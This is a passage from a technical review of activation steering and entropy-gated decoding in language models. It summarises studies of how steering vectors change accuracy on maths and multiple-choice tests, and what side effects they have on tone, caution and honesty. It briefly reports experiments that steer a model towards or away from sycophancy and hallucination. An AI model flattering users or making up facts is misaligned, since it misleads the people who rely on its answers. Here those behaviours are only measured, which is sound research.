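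Methods that rely on entropy miss mistakes the model makes when its entropy is low. An entropy gate skips them, and EDEN doesn't branch at those points. Cao and colleagues sort training problems by answer entropy and treat those with the lowest entropy as the easiest, but a problem that the model always gets wrong in the same way would also rank as easy. In *Beyond the Fork*, Cui (2025) calls such mistakes silent errors and disputes the view that low-entropy tokens are filler in a chain of reasoning.

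The maths experiments with HEST show that few confident answers change. Zhang and colleagues grouped problems by the number of uncertain tokens in the unsteered solution. In all six combinations of model and test, 71–81% of the problems had ten or fewer uncertain tokens. Steering changed accuracy on these problems by between −0.28 and +0.84 points, even though the unsteered model had got 2–11% of them wrong in five of the six combinations. On the few problems with at least 25 uncertain tokens, accuracy rose by 2.9–5.1 points in five of the six combinations.

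### Changing the distribution instead of pushing against it

New information can easily make a confident error improbable. Suppose the second model answers 27, then substitutes it into the equation, and a calculator returns 159 instead of 81. The next prediction depends on that result, and 27 may lose nearly all its probability. A tool result changes the distribution the decoder starts from, as does a prompt or a draft written before a format constraint applies.

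A decoder can sometimes cause such a change with a small bias. If the model has a 10% chance of checking its answer, a bias of 2 towards the word that begins the check raises this to 45%. The same bias on the answer itself would raise its probability by 6 percentage points. Biasing the model towards checking also doesn't require knowing the right answer, though it helps only if the check is reliable.

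Retraining changes the distribution more permanently. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares retraining with steering hidden states and with asking the model to reason step by step. The task is formal reasoning in which a statement's believability can mislead the model, and the score penalises that bias.

| Model, in English | Steering | Fine-tuning | Step-by-step prompt |
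|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 95.0 | 98.6 | 81.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.3 | 98.8 | 69.9 |

Steering did almost as well as fine-tuning here and much better than the prompt, even though each question has one right answer. This is probably because the errors share a cause. If a model leans towards believable conclusions, one vector can counteract that tendency on many questions, but no single vector can correct unrelated arithmetic slips. Performance on factual-knowledge tasks fell sharply, however, as the same vector suppressed the meaning of the text.

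### Steering tone, caution and honesty

In principle, changing the tone should not reduce accuracy. A maths answer can be friendly or curt and still end in 14, and a program can have warmer comments while keeping the same operators. The tone can vary in the words around the determined part, so an ideal intervention would change only those words.

Steering vectors are much less precise than that. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models along about 50 directions each and scored the answers on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of direction and behaviour they tested showed a significant side effect. About 64% of the variation followed one pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers. Some effects were lopsided. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more,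 but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. An operator who steers a maths tutor to be more cautious could therefore get one that shows less of its working.

Honesty is harder still, because it depends on what the model knows. In the three-line example, an honest answer would be "14, but I'm not sure". A vector that adds hedges everywhere would make the model sound equally unsure of an answer it always gets right. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, had a language model rate free-form answers from 0 to 4 for how strongly they showed a behaviour. Steering against sycophancy lowered its score from 2.29 to 1.35, and steering towards it raised the score to 2.77. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08, though with only 24 prompts per behaviour the increase may be chance.

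Even the length of the reasoning can vary only within a narrow range. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) could shorten four models' solutions by only 12–30%, depending on the model, before the output suddenly broke down.

### Measured losses in accuracy

Raj steered four models on seven behaviours, in both directions. In each case, he chose the most effective strength whose estimated loss stayed within 3 points on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests, even at the pessimistic end of the margin of error. At those strengths, accuracy on GSM8K still fell by an average of 10.2 points. The test used only 64 problems, so the average drop is between six and seven answers, and the drop was clear in only 14 of the 56 cases taken individually. Because all the cases used the same 64 problems, the average is less certain than if each case had used different ones.

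An experiment by Bhandari and Wade suggests why multiple-choice tests can miss such a loss. They scored MMLU from a single prediction, so steering only the latest token intervened just once, and the score stayed flat at every steering strength. When they steered every position, including the prompt, the score fell from 0.80 to 0.36. A written solution takes hundreds of predictions, and an error in any of them can affect everything after it.

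*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports a similar collapse. When the competing methods steered all tokens at their strongest settings, the model answered MMLU questions with fragments of web addresses. This did not happen when the same methods steered only the last token of the prompt.

Steering does not always cause large losses. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports the largest change for each of twelve combinations of model and test, and ten of these changes are below 5 points. The other two, 8.5 and 12.3 points, are both on MMLU. The second test, TriviaQA, consists of questions with short factual answers, and neither test would reveal damage that builds up over a long solution.

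### Whether an entropy gate prevents the loss

HEST provides the most direct test on mathematics. Zhang and colleagues added a fixed vector at every token, which changed at least 97% of the solutions in each setting, correcting 205 wrong answers and making 369 right ones wrong. HEST's smaller, gated edits corrected more answers than they made wrong, but small edits at every token also did little harm.

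HEST gained 1.8 points on MATH-500. Moving its small edits from uncertain tokens to paragraph breaks, with about as many edits in total, lost 0.4 points. Keeping them at uncertain tokens but reversing their direction gained 0.4. Small, rare edits therefore seem fairly safe regardless of position or direction. The full 1.8-point gain required both the right positions and a useful direction, although differences of one or two points on 500 problems may be noise.

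*The Density of Thought* (2026) reports a much larger gain, with GSM8K accuracy rising by 10 points to 61.7%. Its method pushes the model towards a reasoning direction when entropy is well above average, and slightly away from it when entropy is well below. All the reported percentages fit a test of just 60 problems, in which case the gain is six more correct answers. Another correction in the same paper that doesn't use entropy as its signal reached 65.0%. The entropy-based method also edits the most predictable tokens, so we can't learn much from its gain about the effect of leaving those tokens alone.

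*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested steering models towards caution and helpfulness by favouring tokens with a high predicted reward. It compared several ways of choosing which tokens to steer: at random, near the start of the answer, at high entropy, or by patterns in the model's attention. Choosing by entropy was the most reliable. On Qwen3 base models, steering 20% of the tokens could match or beat the scores of the fully post-trained versions. These scores come from a reward model that rates harmlessness and helpfulness, so they don't show whether the steered models remained accurate on facts or maths.

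This result seems to conflict with the comparison by Eshraghi and colleagues, in which entropy gates changed toxicity and emotion much less than gates based on alignment with the target, but the two experiments steer differently. Hu and colleagues change the logits of the same prediction whose entropy they measure. Tilting the logits does little at near-certain steps, so skipping those steps loses almost none of the effect. Eshraghi and colleagues edit hidden states, which can have an effect at any step, and their entropy signal lags by one token.

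A gate that tracks the target can fail too. The selective method of Herbster and colleagues largely preserved Llama-3.3-70B's abilities when it steered towards compassion. When it steered towards honesty, the model's MMLU score fell by 16 points, because neutral tokens also fell on the dishonest side of the learned boundary and the method changed text that needed no correction.

None of these experiments combines a change of tone, an entropy gate and a test of mathematical accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested mathematics, but with edits that target confidence rather than tone, and Eshraghi and colleagues steered tone but checked fluency and the following of general instructions. A fair test would compare gated and ungated steering at strengths that change the tone equally, because a gate that barely steers will always appear to preserve accuracy. Bhandari and Wade match strengths this way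 when comparing compressed and uncompressed models, and the same procedure would work for gates.
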